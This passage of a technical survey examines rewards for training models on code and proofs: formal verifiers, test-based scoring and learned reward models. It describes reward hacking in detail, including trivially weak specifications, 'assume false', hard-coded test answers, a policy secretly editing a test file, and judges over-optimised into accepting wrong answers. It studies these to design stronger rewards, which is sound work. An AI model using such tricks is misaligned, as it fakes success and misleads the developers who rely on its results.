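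Trivial specifications became rare. The team examined 115 failures from a model trained with the strength reward and found 4 trivial specifications, 51 that Dafny could not verify and 60 classed as weak. Some of the 60 may not have been weak, because that group includes cases in which the automatic comparison with the reference failed to parse.

"At least as strong as the reference" is also a modest standard, since another language model generated the references. In one example from *Re:Form*, the task is to find a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. After training on verification alone, the model wrote a postcondition requiring only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's width. With the strength reward, it wrote one requiring that the position contain a princess, or that a result of (−1, −1) mean there was none. *Re:Form* calls this strictly stronger than the reference.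 As printed, however, the new postcondition allows results with just one coordinate equal to −1, such as (−1, 3), which the reference forbids.

A deeper limitation is that these rewards favour specifications that fit the code, including its mistakes. In *Re:Form*, the trained model was given a faulty function that was supposed to return the larger of two numbers but always returned the first. The model wrote a specification requiring the result to be at least as large as both numbers, and Dafny rejected the program, as a user would want. During training, though, the model would have received no verification reward for this specification, but would have received it for a weaker one that the faulty code satisfied.

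### Testing the specification

In *SpecRL*, Huang and colleagues reintroduced tests to address weak specifications. Their method runs the program on several inputs and records the outputs. A language model then suggests wrong outputs for the same inputs, which the specification should reject. For a program that returns the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs might be 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A specification that only requires the output to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

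The model's task is the same as in *Re:Form*, and the reward has four parts, each available only if the previous step succeeded:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains a readable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects false outputs | 0.50 × the share rejected |

Under this scoring, the specification "true" would earn 0.50 for any program that verifies, while a serious specification that compiled but could not be proved would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to trivial specifications, as well as to answers that change the code or contain assumptions. The tests are still needed because a specification can be almost empty without being literally "true". One that requires only that the largest element is not negative would still earn at least 0.50, but it would lose most of the remaining 0.50.

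A reward based on the share of false outputs rejected can also favor progress beyond a reference specification. One program searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The reference specification required a report of success to be true but placed no condition on a report of failure, and it rejected 2 of 8 false outputs. A model trained with a strength reward like that of *Re:Form* added that the program must report success if the *first* item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference, so it earned the full reward, although it rejected only 5 of the 8. The model trained on the share of false outputs rejected extended the condition to every position, and its specification rejected all 8.

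Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards on 232 long programs that were not used in training with either reward. The results are for models with 7 billion parameters, given one attempt per program. The first two pass rates are calculated from the relative gains the paper reports.

| Training | Verified | False outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
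| Pass/fail reward for strength | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| Graded reward from false outputs | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

The middle column favours the graded reward, since it uses the same kind of test as the training did. The last column is more convincing because the graded reward still scored higher there, even though that column measures what the pass/fail reward trained for directly. All the figures are low, however, and even the best model produced a specification as strong as the reference for only about one program in seventeen.

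The pass/fail reward depended on a formal proof that one specification implied another, while the graded reward depended on tests. Because the rewards differed in both formality and grading, the result does not show how much grading alone helped. A pass/fail version of the tests, with credit only for rejecting every false output, would have separated the two effects.

The ablations, in which Huang and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, are more informative about gaming. Without the reward for rejecting false outputs, the share rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification step instead raised that share to 29.4%, the highest of any version, but the share of programs that verified dropped below the 1.7% that imitation alone had achieved. The model had learned to write postconditions that were false or could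 not be proved. In the extreme case, the postcondition "false" rejects every output, right or wrong. Using both a verifier and tests leaves less room for gaming, because a verifier alone favors postconditions that are too weak and tests alone favor ones that are too strong.

The score could still be gamed. Each program has only about 12 false outputs, and a specification could reject several of them without describing the program in general. For example, the clause "if the list is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the result is 5" is true of a correct program and rejects 14, 100 and 3. This works like the lookup table that passed the three tests in the first section. It is harder to do here because the model does not see the false outputs, and Huang and colleagues report no such case.

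Huang and colleagues' method also inherits any bugs in the code. It treats whatever the program returns as correct and rewards the model for ruling out other outputs. If the program is faulty, one of those outputs may be the answer the user wanted. The researchers state that they measure how closely a specification describes the code and do not try to infer what its author intended.

### Which failures an audit catches and which come from grading

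The training runs suggest four main ways to game a formal score. The table shows whether a formal audit would catch each one and whether a pass/fail reward would remove the incentive for it. A formal audit here means an integrity check like that of Ma and colleagues.

| Failure | Example | Caught by an audit? | Removed by pass/fail scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak specification | Returning 0 when the result need only be non-negative | No | No |
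| Leaked answer | Calling a helper that computes the result | No | No |
| Altered specification or assumed obligation | Adding a precondition that excludes hard inputs, or writing "assume false" | Yes, if the check covers the trick | No |
| Harvested partial credit | Writing templates that compile but prove nothing | No | Yes |

An audit can detect a changed specification only if the task came with an original. If the model writes the specification, there is no original to compare a weak one with. *Re:Form* had to supply a reference for comparison, and Huang and colleagues had to supply tests. Both remedies add outside information about what the program does, which the verifier cannot provide.

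Changing the scoring rule would not have helped with the cowbell task, because a program that returned 0 fully met the specification, and the reward checked nothing else. Developers have to find specifications this weak before training, as Tan tried to do with the filter, or read a sample of the programs that score well. The five tasks show that the problem occurs, but they are too few to measure how common it is.

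Harvesting partial credit is the only one of the four kinds of gaming that grading causes. Auditors have no reason to flag it, because a program that compiles but fails to verify is a legitimate failure. Credit for the number of obligations proved, from a set fixed in advance as in Ma and colleagues' work, is harder to exploit than credit for compiling.

Removing partial credit also has a drawback, as Tan's filtered run illustrates. If the inferred shares are right, none of the untrained model's 230 evaluation programs verified. A pass/fail reward would have given such a model very little to learn from at first. The credit for compiling may well have helped it reach the point where at least 16% of its programs verified, but may then have drawn it back towards programs that only compiled.

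## Audits of verified code and of the specifications behind it

Audits of finished programs cover thousands of cases, compared with the five tasks that Tan inspected. They involve no training, so they measure how reliable specifications are before a policy can learn their weaknesses.

### Verified programs without a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for generating Python code. A language model writes the program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three collections of programming exercises.

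| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved, for example, that they terminate and never read outside an array, but it had proved nothing about whether their answers were right. The model was following the example in its prompt, which shows a Dafny method with a few expected outputs but no postcondition. Dafny assumes during verification that those outputs are correct and compares them with the real ones only when the program runs, so they work like ordinary tests. Vempaty and colleagues object to summarising the method's results by the acceptance rate alone, but they see no defect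 in the method itself.

The last row of the table comes from a simple automatic check for a postcondition that mentions a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or a function defined in a separate specification file. A program that fails this check may still have a good specification. In the list task, for example, a full postcondition written directly in the program would fail because it names no predicate. The check also passes meaningless postconditions, such as one that refers to a predicate defined as "true". The 1.9% is therefore not the share of programs with a meaningful specification, which could be as high as 5.3%. The finding about missing postconditions is more reliable.

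Of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted on HumanEval, 1,519 passed the standard tests, which reflects the model's skill more than any proof. Only 1,270 passed a stricter set of tests; the other 355 (22%) did not. Programs with a postcondition passed the standard tests less often than those without one (80.2% against 94.2%). The model may have written postconditions mostly for harder problems, so this gap doesn't show that writing them makes the code worse.

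### Verified programs with a specification

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which one agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and a third works on the proof. In an early audit, about 27% of the program parts that Dafny had accepted failed the check for a reference to the specification. One of them returned 0, which satisfied a postcondition that required only a non-negative result, as in Tan's cowbell task. The finished system rejects such parts. The team used it to write Rust programs in which Dafny had verified every part, then ran hidden tests on them.

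| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

If this system's verdict had been used as a training reward, about one in nine rewarded programs in the first collection and one in seven in the second would have failed the tests. The failures could come from weak specifications, which are the obvious explanation, or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues do not say how many failures each caused.

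On VeriContest, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed every check of their preconditions and postconditions. The other 781 had proofs and gave the right answers in the tests, so the fault probably lay in their specifications. These programs would have satisfied a user, but a developer who used their specifications as rewards might have rewarded incorrect code wherever a specification was too weak.

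The same model wrote both the specifications and the programs in this audit. Specifications written by people, like most of those in DafnyBench, may be better, but the audit did not cover them.

### Testing a specification

A specification's precondition or postcondition can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* illustrates this with a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns the first position where it occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if it is absent. The last column of the table below adds how each mistake would affect a verifier's verdict.

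| Mistake in the specification | Test case that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accepts programs that mishandle repeats |
| The precondition does not require sorting | It accepts the invalid list [3, 2, 3] | Rejects fast searches that rely on sorting |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | It rejects the correct answer when 24 is absent | Rejects every program |
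| The postcondition allows any matching position | It accepts position 3 for the number 20 | Accepts programs that return a later match |

A Verus specification is a logical formula meant for the verifier and can't be run directly on test cases, so the researchers extended a tool that turns such formulas into ordinary Rust functions. They then collected test cases for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, including "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every case.

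Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 51.1% to 57.8% for the other leading models and 21.5% to 25.5% for the open models. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve in code. Adding more test cases steadily lowered the success rates, and the hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than reported. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the errors that the test cases caught, which made it a poor substitute for them.

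*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to 189 tasks in Lean, each with a specification that people had reviewed. Its wrong outputs are altered versions of correct ones. One task is to remove the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which leaves [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs include [1, 2, 4], which has the wrong length, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an earlier element, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes a later one. Each breaks a different clause of the postcondition, so a specification that lacks one of these clauses will accept the output that breaks it.

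The best model tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of these tasks. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a system based on current models wrote specifications for 187 of the tasks, and Lean proved 180 of them (96.3%) equivalent to the human-written ones. The two figures come from different procedures, and newer models may have seen the published answers. But writing specifications for short, clearly described functions no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

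### Proving that a task contradicts itself

Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard mainly to find tasks whose tests contradict their description. No honest program can pass such tests, and the faulty problems in EvilGenie suggest that they encourage agents to cheat. SpecGuard looks for the contradiction before any agent attempts the task:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output.
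2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that each test's input reaches the function in the right form.
4. Lean computes the results. If the function fails a test, Lean produces a proof that every program that agrees with the function will fail it too.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the bug reports. They ran SpecGuard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with a simpler method that asks the same model for its opinion five times and takes the majority.

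| | SpecGuard | Majority opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Contradiction proved | 51.1% | none |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Contradiction missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The majority opinion found slightly more contradictions than SpecGuard, although SpecGuard's detection rate was higher with other models, up to 72.8% with Claude Fable 5. SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually marks a task as inconclusive when it cannot reach a verdict, whereas the majority opinion cleared every task it did not reject. A developer with plenty of training tasks can discard the inconclusive ones as well as the rejected ones, which removes about 92% of the contradictory tasks and 24% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are contradictory, this rule would keep about 692 tasks, of which 8 are contradictory. Following the majority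 opinion would keep about 919, of which 40 are contradictory.

SpecGuard also cost less, averaging $0.26 per task against $0.84. Of 22 real contradictions from public software projects, it found nine and proved eight of them, missed one, and returned no verdict on twelve.

A proof from SpecGuard establishes only that the two translations disagree. When Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 of the proofs by hand, they judged 52 faithful to the original task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In a separate review of 99 wrong verdicts, they traced 69% to the step that connects the function with the tests and none to Lean's proof checking. The method also cannot find tests that are merely too weak. The three tests for the list task are consistent with its description, so SpecGuard would have no basis for flagging them, and a program with stored answers would still pass.

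### Tests as a check on the formula

Replacing tests with formal specifications therefore moves testing to an earlier stage, because someone still has to check whether the specification expresses the intended task. The practical ways to do this are to read it, compare it with a trusted reference, or try it on examples.

Test cases are more useful for checking a specification than as a direct reward. If the developer finalizes the specification before training, the policy is scored against it and gains nothing by memorizing the test answers. It can exploit only the mistakes in the specification that the test cases failed to reveal. Specifications are also often short enough to read. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program 9, although the longest specification, at 62 lines, is longer than the longest program. The protection weakens if the model in training also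 writes the specifications, as in SpecRL, because it can then optimize for the test cases again.

Good examples are not always available, however. *Verus-SpecGym* could draw on years of attacks by human competitors, and VERINA on carefully reviewed answers. A developer with such material could also use it to score programs directly, so the formal specification is worth the effort only if it catches wrong programs that the same tests would miss. No study described here measures how often that happens in training.

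### Proofs about 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs were scarce. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected language models to change this, because a proof checker rejects their mistakes and they then have to try again.

Within a year, a project by Anthropic and the startup Theorem showed how much less effort verification now took. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team wrote the specifications by taking existing fuzz tests, which check for crashes on awkward inputs, and turning each into a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic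 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests' entry points that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and the small trusted core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

A report in Russian, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, but they don't need to because Rocq checks the proofs. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

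The guarantee is stated only for the chosen starting points, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover problems caused by concurrency, by libraries that load while the program runs, or by faulty hardware. EconoTimes adds that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

For a training reward, the choice of property matters more than these limits. "Never crashes" applies to nearly every program, so specifying it takes a developer almost no work. But it doesn't describe what the library is supposed to do. A program that exits immediately on every input would satisfy it, so a reward based on it would need another measure of whether the program does its job.

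Many serious errors also cause no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program may charge a customer twice without crashing.

### Where stronger specifications come from

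Published standards are the best ready-made source of specifications. OpenNET reports that in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the standard that defines its format. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on the cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure, with Lean specifications derived from published standards. A program that did nothing could not satisfy specifications like these. But most requests to coding agents are not covered by a published standard.

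Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython*. In practice, the behaviour of its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. By November 2026, reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, and the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Such a translation reproduces CPython's mistakes too, so someone still has to decide which behaviours are bugs.

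Anthropic and Theorem faced the same gap when Claude wrote a verified interpreter for part of Python. The verifier established that the interpreter matched its specification, but not that the specification matched real Python. To check this, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, according to OpenNET. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the around 850 programs with different results were all known edge cases.

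In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce. Their employer sells verification services and has an interest in that conclusion, but the audits support it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

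### Requirements that resist formulas

SpecGuard's results suggest which ordinary programming tasks are hard to formalise. It handles only behaviour that can be described by inputs and outputs, which excludes concurrency and effects on other systems. Within that range, it proved contradictions in 63% to 69% of runs on tasks about simple functions or stored state. The rate fell to 25% where the outcome depended on data or objects prepared for the test, and to 18% where the specification had to include a complicated algorithm. The algorithm tasks mostly gave inconclusive results, while the tasks with prepared data gave wrong verdicts in 27% of runs.

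In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the bug report didn't mention. A better translator would not help with these tasks, because the request doesn't specify the required behaviour. People who request a program usually leave many details open and notice only afterwards which ones mattered.

User interfaces are harder still. A temporal property can require that deleting an account always brings up a confirmation request and that every page offers a way back, but not that people understand the message or find the button. If a reward covers only the provable requirements, training does nothing to preserve the others and creates some pressure to sacrifice them whenever they make a proof harder. Interface work therefore still needs human judgement, or a learned model that imitates it.

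### The cost of checking every attempt

Training multiplies the computing time spent on verification, because each attempt needs at least one check. Agents like those of Ma and colleagues can take up to 20 turns, so a group of eight attempts at one task could call the verifier 160 times. If each call takes ten seconds, the group uses about 27 minutes of computing. Tests that run in a tenth of a second would need 16 seconds. Running the attempts in parallel makes the delay much shorter, but the developer still pays for the processor time. Verifiers also stop after a time limit, so a correct program counts as a failure if its proof takes too long.

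The larger problem may be that many programs never get a proof. In the audit by Vempaty and colleagues, only 52% of attempts on MBPP-Rust and 22% on VeriContest ended in a fully verified program, even though the system could repair failed proofs. Only a graded score would make use of the other attempts.

Checking the specifications is cheap by comparison. At SpecGuard's average price, screening 10,000 tasks would cost about $2,600, which the developer pays only once, however many times the policy attempts each task. Repairing the tasks that fail is more expensive because it may take people who know what each task was meant to require.

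### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

Engineers encountered an exact form of specification gaming in reactive synthesis long before language models wrote code. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds a controller directly from a temporal-logic specification, so the controller is correct by construction. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the system does its job", because few controllers can succeed in every environment.

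Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with a cart. The designer assumes that the cart will return to its charger again and again, which clears the corridor, and requires the robot to make deliveries again and again:

$$\text{GF charged} \;\rightarrow\; \text{GF delivered}$$

Here GF means that something happens infinitely often. The robot can satisfy this formula by parking in front of the charger. The cart then never charges, so the assumption is false and the whole formula is true, even though the robot delivers nothing. The formula is satisfied vacuously, but only because the robot keeps the cart from charging.

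Requiring both halves unconditionally would be too strict, because the robot would fail whenever the cart broke down by itself. *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) instead requires that, at every point, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions. This allows the robot to wait for the cart to pass but not to park at the charger. The paper's algorithm finds controllers that meet this requirement for a widely used class of specifications, and its running time grows at the same rate as the standard method's.

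Ordinary program verifiers mostly avoid this problem, because a precondition concerns inputs that are fixed before the program starts. The problem could return in software that runs continuously and affects its surroundings. For example, a service that must answer requests "as long as the disk has free space" could satisfy its specification by filling the disk.

Katz and Peled grade a conditional property only on runs in which its condition arises. This offers partial protection, since the parked robot would usually score nothing. But a robot that blocked the charger on some runs and delivered properly on the rest could still get full marks, because the rule would ignore the runs in which it blocked the charger. The requirement of Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck excludes that robot too, provided the designer wrote the assumption down.

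## Scores predicted by a learned model instead of computed by a verifier

Many programming tasks have no specification worth proving code against, and even where one exists, checking every attempt takes a lot of computing time. A developer can instead train a second model, called a *reward model*, to estimate from the text of a program or proof whether it is correct, and use that estimate as the reward. This requires no specification and runs no code. The reward model usually outputs a number on a continuous scale, so failed attempts rarely get identical scores. Ma and colleagues accept that a learned reward avoids the limited coverage of tests, but object that it only approximates correctness and that training against it favours outputs that score well without being correct.

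Training can be made faster without a learned model. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a static check, which inspects a program without running it, improved three of the four models they trained and cut training time by up to half for some. But a reward model learns to predict whether a program gives the right answers, which a static check can't determine.

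### Predicting test results

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, built a reward model for code in three steps:

1. They trained a language model on 24,000 programming problems with an ordinary pass/fail test reward, and kept the programs it wrote along the way.
2. They paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one.
3. They trained the reward model to give the passing program in each pair the higher score.

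If the two programs score *r*₊ and *r*₋, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r_+ - r_-)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scale has no natural zero, and a program that does not even parse could score well. Zhu and colleagues therefore convert every score to a positive number and give unparseable programs 0.

Given one correct and one incorrect program, the trained model ranks the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. It also worked better as a reward in GRPO than the tests whose results it had learned to predict. Averaged over four benchmarks, a policy with 8 billion parameters scored 38.6% when trained with the model's predictions and 37.0% when trained with the tests. For a policy with 14 billion parameters, the scores were 43.4% and 39.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the graded score, which is plausible.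 But the test reward was pass/fail, so the comparison does not show that predicted scores are better than graded scores computed from actual test results.

They also tried looser labels for the reward model, counting a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The resulting policy did better on two sets of competition problems but worse on two other benchmarks, and its average fell slightly to 37.9%. Strict pass/fail labels are therefore enough to produce a useful graded score.

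Some of the practical benefits are smaller than the abstract suggests. It reports a gain of 14.6 points from training on 44,000 problems without running any tests, but that gain is over the untrained model. The extra 20,000 problems added about one point over training with the same reward model on the original 24,000. The abstract also reports that the reward model made choosing the best of eight programs ten times faster, but the test-based method spent two thirds of its time writing the tests. Running them took only about 3.5 times as long as scoring the programs with the reward model.

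*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for agents that fix bugs in real projects. The model reads the full record of an agent's work and predicts, with a single "yes" or "no", whether the patch passes the project's tests. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two words.

Two early versions of the reward model were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but training went smoothly with the first and collapsed with the second. The second version gave many failed attempts high scores and many successful ones low scores. Picking the best attempt requires only that the top score go to a good one, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. A developer who chooses a reward model by how well it picks the best attempt may therefore choose one that makes training collapse.

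### Scoring the steps of a proof

Some reward models score each step of a solution. People can label the steps as right or wrong, or a program can complete the solution many times from a given step and count how many attempts succeed. *RM-RF* (2026) describes two labeling methods for code. One labels each line by compiling altered versions of the program, and the other labels reasoning steps by whether the resulting code runs correctly.

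In formal proofs, some of these labels need no prediction. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun treat every step before the first error as sound and every later one as failed. Training on these labels together with the final verdict raised one model's success rate with 64 attempts per theorem from 56.7% to 59.2% on one benchmark and left it unchanged on another. The labels are exact, but Lean checks only whether a step is legal, not whether it makes progress. For example, a prover could rewrite an equation and then change it back without making an error.

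*LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to predict how many steps remain in a proof, using finished proofs with each intermediate state labelled with the number of steps left. The model's average error was 3.15 steps, or 5.08 if it could not see the earlier steps. Using its predictions to decide which partial proof to extend next improved a search's success rate by 3.8%, from a baseline of 41.4%.

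All the training states came from successful proofs, so none were dead ends, and the model would predict a finite number of remaining steps even where no proof exists. In a search, this error wastes time. George and colleagues hope to use the predictions as a training reward, but a policy could then learn to reach states that the model wrongly predicts are nearly finished.

### Language models as judges

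A general language model can also grade the work directly. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this for Lean proofs. It contains 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and an incorrect one, which may have a single small change, misleading comments or needless length. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded each proof separately, it gave the correct one the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. When it saw both proofs together, it chose the correct one regardless of their order in 59.8% of pairs.

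Models trained to write Lean proofs did much worse, scoring at most 24.4% on the second measure, about what guessing would achieve. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first proof.

Newer models may be much better judges, but none of the benchmark's 250 pairs tests whether a judge can rank *failed* proofs by how close they came. That ranking is where a learned reward would be useful, since Lean can already separate correct proofs from incorrect ones without error. Ulusan and colleagues also did not train a policy on the judges' scores.

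The best evidence for judges as rewards comes from proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a judge to list a proof's problems and score it, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. The judge could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so Shao and colleagues added a second judge that checks whether the reported problems exist.

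They then trained a model to write proofs, with the judge's score as most of the reward. As this model improved, they retrained the judge on its new proofs. Human experts gave the final system 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The result also depended on extensive search, with 64 checks of each candidate proof, so it does not measure the effect of the training reward alone. But it shows that a learned score can help a model write very good proofs, at least when developers keep correcting the judge.

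### How predicted and true correctness separate

A policy trained for long enough against a reward model learns to produce outputs that the model scores too highly. This is called over-optimisation, and it means the predicted score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes earlier work showing that the gap between predicted score and true quality grows predictably with the strength of optimisation, and that retraining the reward model slows this growth with diminishing returns.

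*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the gap between judged and actual correctness on school mathematics. A model with 4 billion parameters answered questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the result.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
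| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

At the start, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones. One round of training cut the difference to 6 points. This difference is the quantity *J* from the section on theory, and learning stalls when it reaches zero. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

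Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. With reasoning, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points, partly because there were fewer wrong answers and the gap cannot exceed their share. The gap can therefore be largest on hard tasks, where a graded reward is most useful.

The evidence for code is less complete. On competition programming problems, a small untrained model that judged its own programs accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Zhou reports that the pattern found in mathematics also appears in code when a judge only selects the best of several candidates. In training, Zhu and colleagues tried two existing reward models on their 44,000 problems. With one, the policy's answers became extremely long and the predicted scores fell, which is a collapse but not over-optimisation. With the other, performance declined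 throughout training, which looks more like over-optimisation, although the decline alone does not show that the predicted scores kept rising.

Adding more judges helped little, as judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers even when all of them had to agree. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, even though the judge was shown the correct answer. Limiting how far the policy could drift from its starting point prevented the worst of this.

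Zhou found that a better remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the improvement lasted when Zhou used the judge as the training reward. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. It would also be harder to apply to code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a developer would need tests or a proof to compare them.

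A predicted score therefore loses the main advantage of a formal score, which is that it covers every permitted input. At best, a predicted score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten similar programs were correct in the data used to check the predictions. That rate may no longer hold once training changes which programs the policy writes. Predicted scores are still graded, but they estimate how likely the whole program is to be correct, while the obligation ratio measures how much remains unproved. A convincing program with one fatal error can therefore receive a higher predicted score than a sound but visibly unfinished one.

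### Combining predictions with a final check

A developer can use predictions and still reserve the full reward for work that passes a real check. What a wrong prediction costs depends on where it enters:

| Use of the prediction | What it ranks | Effect of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the checker's reward | All attempts | Can teach the policy to write convincing failures |
| Multiplied by the checker's verdict | Accepted attempts only | Can favour the worse of two accepted programs |
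| Guiding a search | Unfinished attempts | Wastes computing time |

Shum and colleagues added the predicted score to a reward based on the project's tests. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 plus its predicted score, a failed patch earned only the predicted score, and an unfinished attempt lost 0.5. The trained agent fixed 54.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on tests alone. An agent trained only on predicted scores improved faster at first but levelled off lower than the agent trained on both.

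With this rule, a failed patch never outscores a successful one. But like the bonus for a full proof, the test result is a safeguard only in groups that contain a success. In groups without one, which attempts the policy learns from depends largely on the predictions. The combination is reasonable when successes are fairly common and the developer keeps retraining the reward model, but riskier when the policy almost never succeeds.

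In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) calculated the reward by multiplying the test verdict (1 or 0) by a second model's predicted probability that the solution is one of a set of example solutions. This second model, a discriminator, learns to tell the examples from the policy's own solutions, and keeps learning as the policy changes. Its score therefore measures resemblance to the examples, not correctness. In a bug-fixing experiment, training on the discriminator's score alone did not improve accuracy.

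The discriminator was very effective against one kind of cheating. The policy had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its solution with the test file, which it could secretly edit. Under the test reward alone, the gap between apparent and true success stayed above 96%, even with penalties for drifting from the starting model. With the discriminator, the gap was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly early in training, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. However, an edited test file is easy to spot, and Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent gaming.

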